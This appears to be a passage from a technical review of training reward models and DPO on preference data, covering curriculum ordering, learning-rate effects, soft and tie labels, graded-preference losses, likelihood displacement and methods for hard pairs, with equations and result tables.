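A second study, *Two Minds Better Than One* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2025), measures how sorting affects reward-model accuracy and uses human labels. It trains two reward models side by side and, before each pass through the data, sorts the pairs from the widest reward gap to the narrowest. Within each batch, each model picks the pairs on which its own loss is lowest, and the other model trains on them. This filters out suspicious labels.

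They also tested the parts separately, with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. To simulate bad annotation, they reversed 20% or 40% of the labels at random. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench.

| Training | Original labels | 20% reversed | 40% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, ordinary training | 66.5% | 65.8% | 64.4% |
| One model, sorted pairs | 73.7% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
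| Two models, filtering without sorting | 75.1% | 74.1% | 72.3% |
| Two models, filtering and sorting | 77.6% | 76.2% | 74.4% |

Sorting alone, without discarding any pairs, improved accuracy by about 7 points. When the models had already filtered the data, sorting added only 2 to 3 points. This overlap suggests that sorting works partly as a mild filter. Pairs whose labels conflict with the model's predictions come last in each pass, where a falling learning rate would give them little weight.

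This is the best evidence that order improves a reward model trained on human labels, but it comes from one dataset and one small model, without error bars, and the ablation has no hard-to-easy run. RewardBench also seems fairly insensitive to label quality here. With 40% of the labels reversed, the ordinary model's RewardBench score fell by only 2 points, while its accuracy on held-out HH-RLHF pairs fell from 68% to 60%.

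### Ordering by what the response reveals alone

A reward model can often guess which response people preferred without considering the prompt, for instance by choosing the longer one. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this on a strong existing reward model. They replaced the prompts in its training data with others from the same dataset, and the reward gaps between responses stayed centred on their original values.

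Their method splits each reward gap into a part that depends on the prompt and a part that does not. The prompt-free gap is the number $c$ that satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[\sigma\big(\Delta_r(x') - c\big)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Here $\Delta_r(x')$ is the gap between the reward model's scores for the same two responses as answers to prompt $x'$. The average is over the real prompt and a sample of others. Suppose the gap is 3 with the real prompt and 1 with a single, equally weighted alternative. The prompt-free gap is then 2, and the real prompt accounts for the remaining 1. If the gap with the alternative were −3 instead, the prompt-free gap would be 0 and the real prompt would account for all 3.

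At each step, Mao and colleagues train on pairs with small or negative prompt-free gaps and put the others back for later. This is closer to hard-first than to easy-first order. For example, if most preferred responses in a dataset are longer and the model has begun to reward length, a pair in which people preferred the shorter response will tend to have a negative prompt-free gap and get priority, even though the model gets such pairs wrong.

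On such a dataset, built so that the longer response was preferred in 80% of pairs, average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 50.6% to 55.8%. With 300,000 pairs from a standard collection, it rose from 72% to 82% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and from 66% to 75% for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. Both models improved by 9 points on SHP, which has human labels. When the reward models were used to choose the best of 32 responses, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 44.7% with the new method and 35.8% with ordinary training.

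These gains over three seeds are large, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of order. A pair can return to the pool only a limited number of times, so the model may never train on some pairs with large prompt-free gaps.

### A curriculum of users in robotics

CurriPO, a robotics method, orders users rather than pairs. Kim and Choi (2026), in *To Go Far, Go Together*, train one reward model per user in the ordinary way, from that user's comparisons of short movements. The curriculum begins afterwards, when the robot learns behaviour that each user likes. For some users, a high reward is hard to reach from scratch, so CurriPO first trains the robot for users who are easier to please. For a harder user, it starts from the saved behaviour that scores highest under that user's reward model.

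Kim and Choi tested this on two simulated robots with programmed users, who preferred particular speeds, heights or levels of energy use. Average satisfaction was 1.2 to 2.1 times that of the best alternative. The result concerns the order in which a robot pursues finished reward models, so it is not evidence about the order of preference pairs.

### Why order could matter

The order of training pairs can affect which labels a reward model predicts. Suppose a model with a single weight, starting at zero, is trained on two pairs with the same feature difference of 1 but opposite labels. With a learning rate of 1, the first label moves the weight to 0.5. The second moves it back by 0.62, a larger step because the model now predicts the opposite label. The weight ends at −0.12, so the model predicts the later label. If the learning rate had fallen to 0.25 before the second update, the weight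 would have ended at 0.34, and the model would have predicted the earlier label.

In a longer run, the effect of the pair at step $t$ on the final weight is roughly proportional to

$$\eta_t \prod_{s>t} (1 - \eta_s h)$$

where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate at step $t$. The curvature $h$ measures how strongly training pulls the weight back towards its best-fitting value. For one feature, it equals the average information per label, $x^2 p(1-p)$. The first factor is the size of the step, and the product shows how much of that step survives the later ones.

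At a constant learning rate, the last pairs always have the most influence, because no later updates wear them away. When the rate falls linearly to zero, the influence of a pair with a share $v$ of training still to come is approximately proportional to

$$v\,e^{-a v^2/2}$$

where $a$ is the curvature times the peak learning rate times the number of steps. This expression is largest at $v = 1/\sqrt{a}$. If $a$ is 16, the most influential pairs come three quarters of the way through training. If $a$ is 1 or less, they come at the very start. Sorting therefore also weights the pairs, and the learning-rate schedule and the length of training determine which pairs get the most weight.

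Studies of pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict text, support this account. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) measured a finished model's loss on each part of its training data. When the learning rate fell in steps, this loss could be lowest on text seen well before the end of training. Placing high-quality text at that point worked better than placing it elsewhere.

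In *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on text sorted from low to high quality. Sorted text clearly beat shuffled text at a constant learning rate, but the advantage shrank when the rate fell further or for longer. They recovered much of the advantage by lowering the rate only to about a third of its peak and by averaging the last few saved versions of the model, which reduces noise without shrinking the updates.

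The learning-rate schedule can reverse which order is better. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) reports more than 250 runs in which models trained on web text and a fixed amount of mathematical text. When the learning rate fell throughout training, the models learned the mathematics better if it came early, mixed with web text, but when the rate was constant, they learned it better if it all came at the end. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar contrast on a smaller scale. Extra curated text in the last tenth of training gave the best score when the learning rate had stayed high until then, but slightly lowered the score when the rate had been falling all along.

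These pretraining runs put their best text last, when the falling learning rate means the model learns less from it. Easy-to-hard preference training usually puts its least reliable labels last, so a falling learning rate could protect a reward model from bad labels. But the reward model could also learn less from the random pairs at the end of Curriculum-RLAIF, which most resemble the responses it will have to score.

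Order could also matter because early updates determine what the model can learn from later ones. If training adjusts only a final layer on fixed features, order should not make a lasting difference, because the loss has no separate local minima and any order approaches the same lowest value given enough time. Training the full network also changes the features, so a model that first learns to recognise relevance might interpret a subtle pair differently from one that first learns to recognise length.

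Evidence for such lasting effects is mixed. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that small models went through the same broad phases of learning whatever the order of their data. It suggests that a curriculum may help mainly by keeping the end of training stable. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) took the text seen before the best point of each of three curriculum runs, shuffled it and trained new models on it. These models did better than models trained in the ordinary way on all the text, but worse than the original ordered runs. Both the choice of text and its order seem to have helped, though using the best point of each ordered run tilts the comparison in favor of order.

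Easy-to-hard order may help for a third reason, which is that some labels are wrong. A network tends to learn patterns that many examples share before it memorises exceptions, so a model that sees clean pairs first may be less affected by wrong labels later. *When Do Curricula Work?* compared thousands of easy-to-hard, hard-to-easy and random orderings of images, using a training set that grew during training. Easy-to-hard order could help when training time was short or the data were noisy, but hard-to-easy order did not. Reward models often train under both conditions, since preference labels are noisy and many teams make only one or two passes through them.

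### Which explanations researchers have tested on preference data

The claim that reward models learn wrong labels late has the most direct support. Zhang, Jing and colleagues reversed 40% of the labels in a preference dataset and examined the 40% of pairs on which an ordinary reward model had the highest loss. Of those pairs, 78% had reversed labels, compared with the 40% expected by chance, so the model was evidently slower to fit the wrong labels than the right ones.

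It is less clear that this explains the benefit of sorting. If sorting helped mainly by postponing wrong labels, it should help more when more labels are wrong. But the benefit stayed near 7 points whether Zhang, Jing and colleagues reversed none, 20% or 40% of the labels. RewardBench scores change little with label noise, which may have hidden a difference. Randomly reversed labels also differ from human errors, which are most common on near-ties.

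Lin, Li and colleagues' results offer some support for updating difficulty scores as the model changes. Re-sorting the data before each stage, using new scores from the reward model being trained, gave an average win rate 1.8 points higher than sorting it once with an outside model. The two methods also used different scorers, so the updates may not explain the gain. Li, Chen and Lu (2026) found in *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* that, during reinforcement learning on school mathematics, individual problems became easier and harder again as the model changed. Moving on to moderately harder problems raised accuracy from 64.5% to 65.9%, but moving on to the hardest ones lowered it to 64.1%. A correctness checker supplied the rewards in that study, so it did not involve near-ties or disputed labels.

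The reversed stages in Curriculum-RLAIF are equally consistent with early pairs shaping later learning and with the model forgetting whatever came first. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could train two reward models on different early stages, followed by the same long final stage. If early pairs have a lasting effect, the two models should still differ at the end.

None of these reward-model experiments compared easy-to-hard and random order under different learning-rate schedules. Croitoru and colleagues' curriculum for image generators worked with a constant learning rate, so a falling rate cannot be the only reason that preference curricula help, although their growing pool meant that the model trained more often on the easy pairs. For reward models, a simple experiment would be to record the learning rate that each pair receives in a sorted run, then train on the same pairs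 in shuffled order at their recorded rates. If the shuffled run did as well, the benefit would come from giving hard pairs less weight, and a trainer could get it without sorting.

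## What should be done with a pair once it is known to be hard?

The best treatment depends on why the pair is hard. More votes or a softer label will help when annotators waver at random, but not when they share a bias. Some correctly labeled pairs also harm training, because DPO handles very similar responses badly. A team can drop a hard pair, move it to the end of training, change its label or weight, or use a different loss function.

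### One vote under three labels

Suppose five people compare two answers and three of them prefer A. A hard label records only that A won. The loss is then $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the model's reward for A minus its reward for B. This loss keeps falling as $\Delta$ grows, however large $\Delta$ already is.

A soft label records the share of votes, $p = 0.6$, and weights the two outcomes accordingly:

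$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{soft}} = -p\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

This loss is lowest at $\Delta = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is $\log 1.5$, or about 0.41. Training on the five votes as five separate pairs gives the same optimal gap. The team could also label the pair a tie, which pushes the gap towards zero.

In the table, a positive push widens the gap in A's favour. The last row uses Davidson's tie model, explained below.

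| Label | Gap it pushes toward | Push at a gap of 0 | Push at a gap of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard label for A | No upper limit | +0.50 | +0.27 |
| Soft label of 0.6 | 0.41 | +0.10 | −0.13 |
| Tie | 0 | 0 | −0.12 |

In DPO, these targets apply to the change from the starting model. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, use an earlier result that the ideal model multiplies the starting odds of A against B by $\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, a soft label of $p = 0.6$ raises those odds about 58-fold. A tie ($p = 0.5$) leaves them unchanged, so if the starting model is 50 times as likely to write A as B, the ideal model is too.

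Soft labels assume that every vote is an independent draw from the same probability. If that holds, they also avoid a problem with majority labels, which get the order right more often than single votes do but exaggerate the reward gap. Suppose 60% of annotators would prefer the better response in each of many similar pairs. A majority of five picks it 68% of the time, so a model trained on majority labels learns an average gap of 0.77 instead of 0.41.

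A share based on five votes is still a rough estimate. The estimated gap of 0.41 has a standard error of about 0.9, and five people choosing between two equally good answers would split 3 to 2, in either direction, 62.5% of the time. Adding one imaginary vote to each side gives a more cautious label of 0.57 and a target gap of 0.29. With a single vote, the share is always 0 or 1, so a soft label needs repeated votes or an outside estimate of $p$.

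### Recording a tie

If annotators can answer "no preference", the simplest rule counts a tie as half a win and half a loss, which is a soft label of 0.5. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* notes that this can work well for estimating strengths, but not for predicting how often each outcome occurs.

Two older models make the tie a separate outcome. Rao and Kupper (1967) reasoned that a judge cannot perceive a difference below some threshold $\alpha$:

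$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(\Delta - \alpha), \qquad P(B \succ A) = \sigma(-\Delta - \alpha)$$

The remaining probability goes to a tie. Davidson (1970) instead wanted the odds of A winning against B winning to stay at $e^{\Delta}$, as in the Bradley–Terry model, and made the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta} + 2\nu e^{-\Delta/2}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = 2\nu e^{-\Delta/2}\,P(A \succ B)$$

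A larger $\alpha$ or $\nu$ makes ties more common. The table uses $\alpha = \log 3$ and $\nu = 1$, the values that Chen, Yang and colleagues chose. With these values, two equally good responses tie half the time.

| Reward gap, A over B | Rao–Kupper: A / tie / B | Davidson: A / tie / B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 / 0.50 / 0.25 | 0.25 / 0.50 / 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.48 / 0.42 / 0.11 | 0.39 / 0.47 / 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.87 / 0.11 / 0.02 | 0.67 / 0.30 / 0.03 |

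To train with either model, a team uses $-\log P(\text{tie})$ as the loss for tied pairs and $-\log P(A \succ B)$ for the rest. Both models treat a tie as a sign that the responses are nearly equal. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) notes that statisticians developed them for contests where ties were in the minority and occurred between nearly equal players. The models suit a tie from someone who compared two answers and found them equally good, but not a tie from someone who didn't read them or from five people with firm, opposing views.

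Most projects force a choice instead. In *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) showed that an ordinary reward model learns reward gaps that are too small if people follow the Rao–Kupper model but must pick a side at random whenever they perceive a tie. With the threshold above, it learns true gaps of 0.2, 1 and 3 as 0.15, 0.77 and 2.54. The order of the responses never changes. The shrinkage of 15–25% is also fairly even, and it matters less than it might seem because the scale of a reward is a convention.

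They also propose a correction for datasets without ties, which adjusts the model's gap inside the loss. As published, it seems to adjust the gap in the wrong direction. It enlarges the gap before computing the loss, so the model can fit the labels with a smaller gap and would learn a true gap of 1 as 0.58. The correction still raised a very small model's accuracy on HH-RLHF from 53% to as much as 60%, so something else must explain the improvement. All four accuracies in the test are multiples of 1/240, which suggests a small test set.

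In a second experiment, Liu, Ge and Zhu had two language models mark ties among the more than 160,000 pairs in HH-RLHF. One marked 847 and the other 3,553. A language model trained with the tie loss did better relative to ordinary DPO as the share of tied pairs grew, and its lead was clearest when every pair was a tie. But the tie loss has zero gradient when the reward gap is zero, which is where DPO training starts, so a model trained with it on ties alone should barely change. Its lead in the all-ties case therefore shows that arbitrary labels on ties do damage, but not that a model learns anything useful from ties.

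Chen, Yang and colleagues provide a better test, because they compare the tie losses with ordinary DPO on clear pairs alone. They sampled 32 translations of each sentence and scored them automatically. The best and worst formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tie. For summaries of Reddit posts, they treated the pair with the smallest implicit gap for each post as a tie.

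Adding the ties to ordinary DPO made the results worse on all three test sets. With the Rao–Kupper or Davidson loss, the models did about as well as DPO on clear pairs only and drifted less from the starting model. They also judged close pairs more sensibly. On held-out translations, a model trained only on clear pairs recognised 33% of the ties under the Rao–Kupper rule, and one trained with the Rao–Kupper loss recognised 72%. Recording ties prevented overconfidence but did not produce better translations or summaries. An automatic score or a model defined every tie in these experiments, so it is not known how well the losses work when people label the ties.

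Equal ratings are a poor substitute for asking people directly which response they prefer. In Wang, Bukharin and colleagues' HelpSteer2 data, annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs where both had the same helpfulness score.

### Using the strength of a preference

If annotators grade their preferences, a team can keep the hard label and change how strongly the pair counts. Meta introduced a margin loss for this with Llama 2, and Wang, Bukharin and colleagues proposed a scaled loss as an alternative:

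$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = -\log\sigma(\Delta - m), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{scaled}} = -m\log\sigma(\Delta)$$

Here $m$ is the strength on HelpSteer2's scale, from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better". The margin loss treats these grades as distances on the reward scale, so the reward for a "much better" response should exceed the other response's by about 3 or more. The scaled loss assumes only that stronger preferences deserve more weight, and has the same effect as showing the model a "much better" pair three times.

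The margin loss pushes even near-ties apart harder than ordinary training does. At a gap of zero, it pushes a "slightly better" pair apart with a strength of 0.73 and a "much better" pair with 0.95, while ordinary training uses 0.5 for both. The scaled loss uses 0.5 and 1.5. Chen, Yang and colleagues observe that a fixed margin is the Rao–Kupper model without its ties, since both use $\sigma(\Delta - \alpha)$ as the probability of a win.

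Wang, Bukharin and colleagues compared the losses on the same 6,766 pairs, using a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They trained reward models both from scratch and from a model already trained to predict helpfulness ratings.

| Loss | RewardBench, from scratch | RewardBench, from the ratings model | DPO version, AlpacaEval 2 adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5 | 92.7 | 40.4% |
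| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 | 41.1% |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 | 41.0% |

The scaled loss gave the best reward model both times. Its advantage was about one point, which is small given that a RewardBench score has a sampling error of roughly half a point. On the hardest chat comparisons, between good and excellent answers, the model trained from scratch with the scaled loss scored 83.5, against 80.3 with the ordinary loss and 78.5 with the margin loss. For DPO, the differences are within the margin of error.

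This matched comparison supports giving slight preferences less weight than clear ones once the most doubtful labels are gone. It does not show what to do with the closest pairs, because the filtering described earlier had already removed them. RGPO also multiplies the loss by a weight, but bases that weight on annotator reliability rather than the strength of the preference.

### When a correct label does harm

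The DPO loss falls as the preferred response's log-probability rises relative to the rejected one's, and this can happen while both responses become less probable. Suppose each response starts with a log-probability of −40, and training lowers the preferred one to −45 and the rejected one to −60. With $\beta = 0.1$, the implicit reward gap grows from 0 to 1.5, so the loss falls. But the preferred response is now about 150 times less probable, and the probability that both responses lost has moved to other responses.

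Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement, which they define as the probability of preferred responses falling while the loss improves. They demonstrated it by training a 1-billion-parameter model on a single prompt to prefer the one-word answer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No", averaged over ten runs, fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, while the probability of "Yes" rose. The update moves the model towards what distinguishes "No" from "Never". Much of what the two words share, such as their negative meaning, cancels out, so a word with the opposite meaning can become more likely.

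Displacement is harmless if the probability goes to equally good responses, such as "no" without a capital letter. It did harm when Razin and colleagues tried to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests. They had the model write two responses to each request and preferred refusals to compliance. For more than 70% of the requests, both responses were refusals, and a reward model chose the better one. DPO lowered the refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. Choosing at random between similar responses gave about the same result, so bad labels were not the cause.

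Their analysis traces displacement to pairs whose responses look alike to the model. They measure this with the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES):

$$\text{CHES} = \langle h_w, h_l\rangle - \lVert h_w\rVert^2$$

Here $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the sums of the model's internal representations over the tokens of the preferred and rejected responses. When the researchers trained models on sets of 512 pairs with different scores, the preferred responses' probability always fell more when the scores were higher. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict how much it fell. Training only on the 5% of refusal pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop in refusals. Adding a term to the training loss that directly raises the preferred response's probability also prevented the drop, but filtering increased refusals more.

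A high CHES score indicates that two responses are similar, but they may still differ in quality. The two sums that differ by one digit are nearly identical as text, though one is right and the other wrong. Two very different poems could be equally good and have a low score. A team worried about displacement should therefore look for pairs with similar responses rather than pairs with small rating gaps.

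*DPO-Shift* (2025) found that displacement also affects responses outside the training data, and *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes much of the displacement to a few tokens whose probability collapses. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) replaces DPO's penalty for drifting from the starting model, which reduced displacement in its experiments. The paper proves that a condition on such a penalty is necessary, but not that it is sufficient.

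### Training hard pairs with another objective

*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* introduces MixDPO, which uses DPO for clear pairs and supervised fine-tuning for close ones. Pang and colleagues first divided UltraFeedback into three groups by rating gap, drew 5,000 pairs from each and trained Llama-3-8B on them with DPO. Win rates fell as the gaps narrowed. Sorting the pairs from easy to hard also worked better than random order, though the paper shows these comparisons only as charts.

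They then set a threshold of 0.5 on the rating gap, which puts 7,387 pairs, about 12% of the dataset, in the hard group. The model trains with DPO on the other pairs first. For the hard ones, it ignores the rejected response and learns to reproduce the preferred one, whose $T$ tokens are $y_{w,1},\dots,y_{w,T}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(y_{w,t}\mid x,\,y_{w,<t})$$

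This loss cannot lower the preferred response's probability on that pair, and a reversed label does little damage if both responses are good. It assumes that the preferred response is worth imitating, which a preference label does not guarantee.

| Test | Llama-3-8B: DPO | Selective DPO | MixDPO | Mistral-7B: DPO | Selective DPO | MixDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | 9.4% | 8.9% | 14.4% | 5.1% | 3.9% | 7.7% |
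| AlpacaEval 2, raw | 16.8% | 30.4% | 36.7% | 4.7% | 5.5% | 6.7% |
| Arena-Hard | 20.4% | 20.5% | 16.6% | 10.0% | 10.2% | 10.2% |
| MT-Bench (0–10) | 5.94 | 5.82 | 6.17 | 5.14 | 4.98 | 5.55 |

On Arena-Hard, the Llama model did worse with MixDPO than with ordinary DPO, although Pang and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent. The DPO models also came from another research group, so the runs may differ in more than the method. On AlpacaEval 2, MixDPO beat DPO in three further settings, one with a Qwen model, one with the Argilla data and one with an instruction-tuned Llama.

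The gain depends heavily on the threshold. At a threshold of 1.0, which sends 18,653 pairs to supervised training, the Llama model's length-adjusted win rate drops to 6.5%, below DPO. At 1.5, which puts half the dataset in the hard group, it is 3.8%, almost the same as the starting model's. Supervised training on every preferred response gave 0.3%. A small amount of supervised training seems to help, but a larger amount undoes the preference training.

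It is also unclear whether the hard pairs taught the model anything. Compared with stopping before them, adding the supervised stage improved the length-adjusted win rate but not the raw one, and the researchers credit the stage with curbing long answers. Imitating any 7,000 decent responses might have curbed them too. In one run, the researchers swapped the hardest tenth of the pairs with the next hardest, so the model trained with DPO on the hardest tenth and imitated responses from the next hardest. The length-adjusted win rate fell to 8.7%. This could mean that DPO on the hardest pairs is harmful or that imitating them is especially useful. A run that discarded the hardest pairs and imitated others would distinguish between these explanations.

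Likelihood displacement may not explain the result either. On the same data, three losses designed to prevent displacement scored between 4.3% and 4.6%, and filtering by CHES reached 8.1% at best, all below ordinary DPO's 9.4%. Unless those baselines were poorly tuned, displacement did not limit DPO's performance on UltraFeedback.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, keep the comparison but drop the loss. Their method, ComPO, first trains with DPO on pairs to which the starting model assigns clearly different log-probabilities. For the rest, which differ by 3 or less, it proceeds as follows:

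1. Make 1,600 to 1,800 small random changes to the weights of the model's last layer.
2. Check whether each change makes the preferred responses more probable and the rejected ones less probable, on average over a small batch.
3. Move the weights in a direction that combines the changes that passed and the opposites of those that failed.
4. Skip the batch if no more than 20% of the changes passed.

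A change that lowers both probabilities fails the check, so ComPO discourages displacement. The method assumes that the label is right and that small random changes can reveal a useful direction. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 1.3 to 3.2 points higher than ordinary DPO's for all four models tested. Dropping the close pairs without replacing them left the win rate within 0.4 points of DPO's, so the extra stage produced the gain. But these results are mostly from single runs, and Arena-Hard scores barely changed for three models and fell from 14.4% to 10.5% for the fourth.

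### Matching the remedy to the cause

A 3-to-2 vote can arise in any of the four ways described earlier, and each calls for something different.

| Why the vote was close | What helps | What does not |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | More votes, with training on their share | Treating a narrow majority as certain |
| A bias that annotators share | Clearer instructions, both orders, a bias term in the model | More votes of the same kind |
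| Firm disagreement | Separate rewards for people or groups | A tie or a single soft label |
| No preference | A recorded tie | Forcing a choice |

More votes are expensive, so a project should collect them where the answer matters. If both replies are acceptable, as with the two birthday messages, recording a tie costs less and loses almost nothing.

A team can also estimate a shared bias and remove it, much as the combined annotator model does for position. Suppose $z$ is the difference in length between A and B, and $b$ is how strongly length sways annotators. The team fits

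$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(\Delta + bz)$$

to the whole dataset and then scores responses by $\Delta$ alone. But subtracting the whole effect of length would penalise longer answers that really are better. For position, *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* cites a 1977 method that handles order effects and ties together.

Firm disagreement is the case that soft labels and ties handle worst. Suppose 60% of people prefer the detailed answer with a gap of 3, and 40% prefer the short one equally strongly. The detailed answer then wins

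$$0.6\,\sigma(3) + 0.4\,\sigma(-3) \approx 0.59$$

of the votes, so a model with one reward for everybody would learn a gap of only about 0.37. A model with a separate gap for each camp could give each of them the answer they want, provided the dataset records who cast each vote and the same people judged many pairs.
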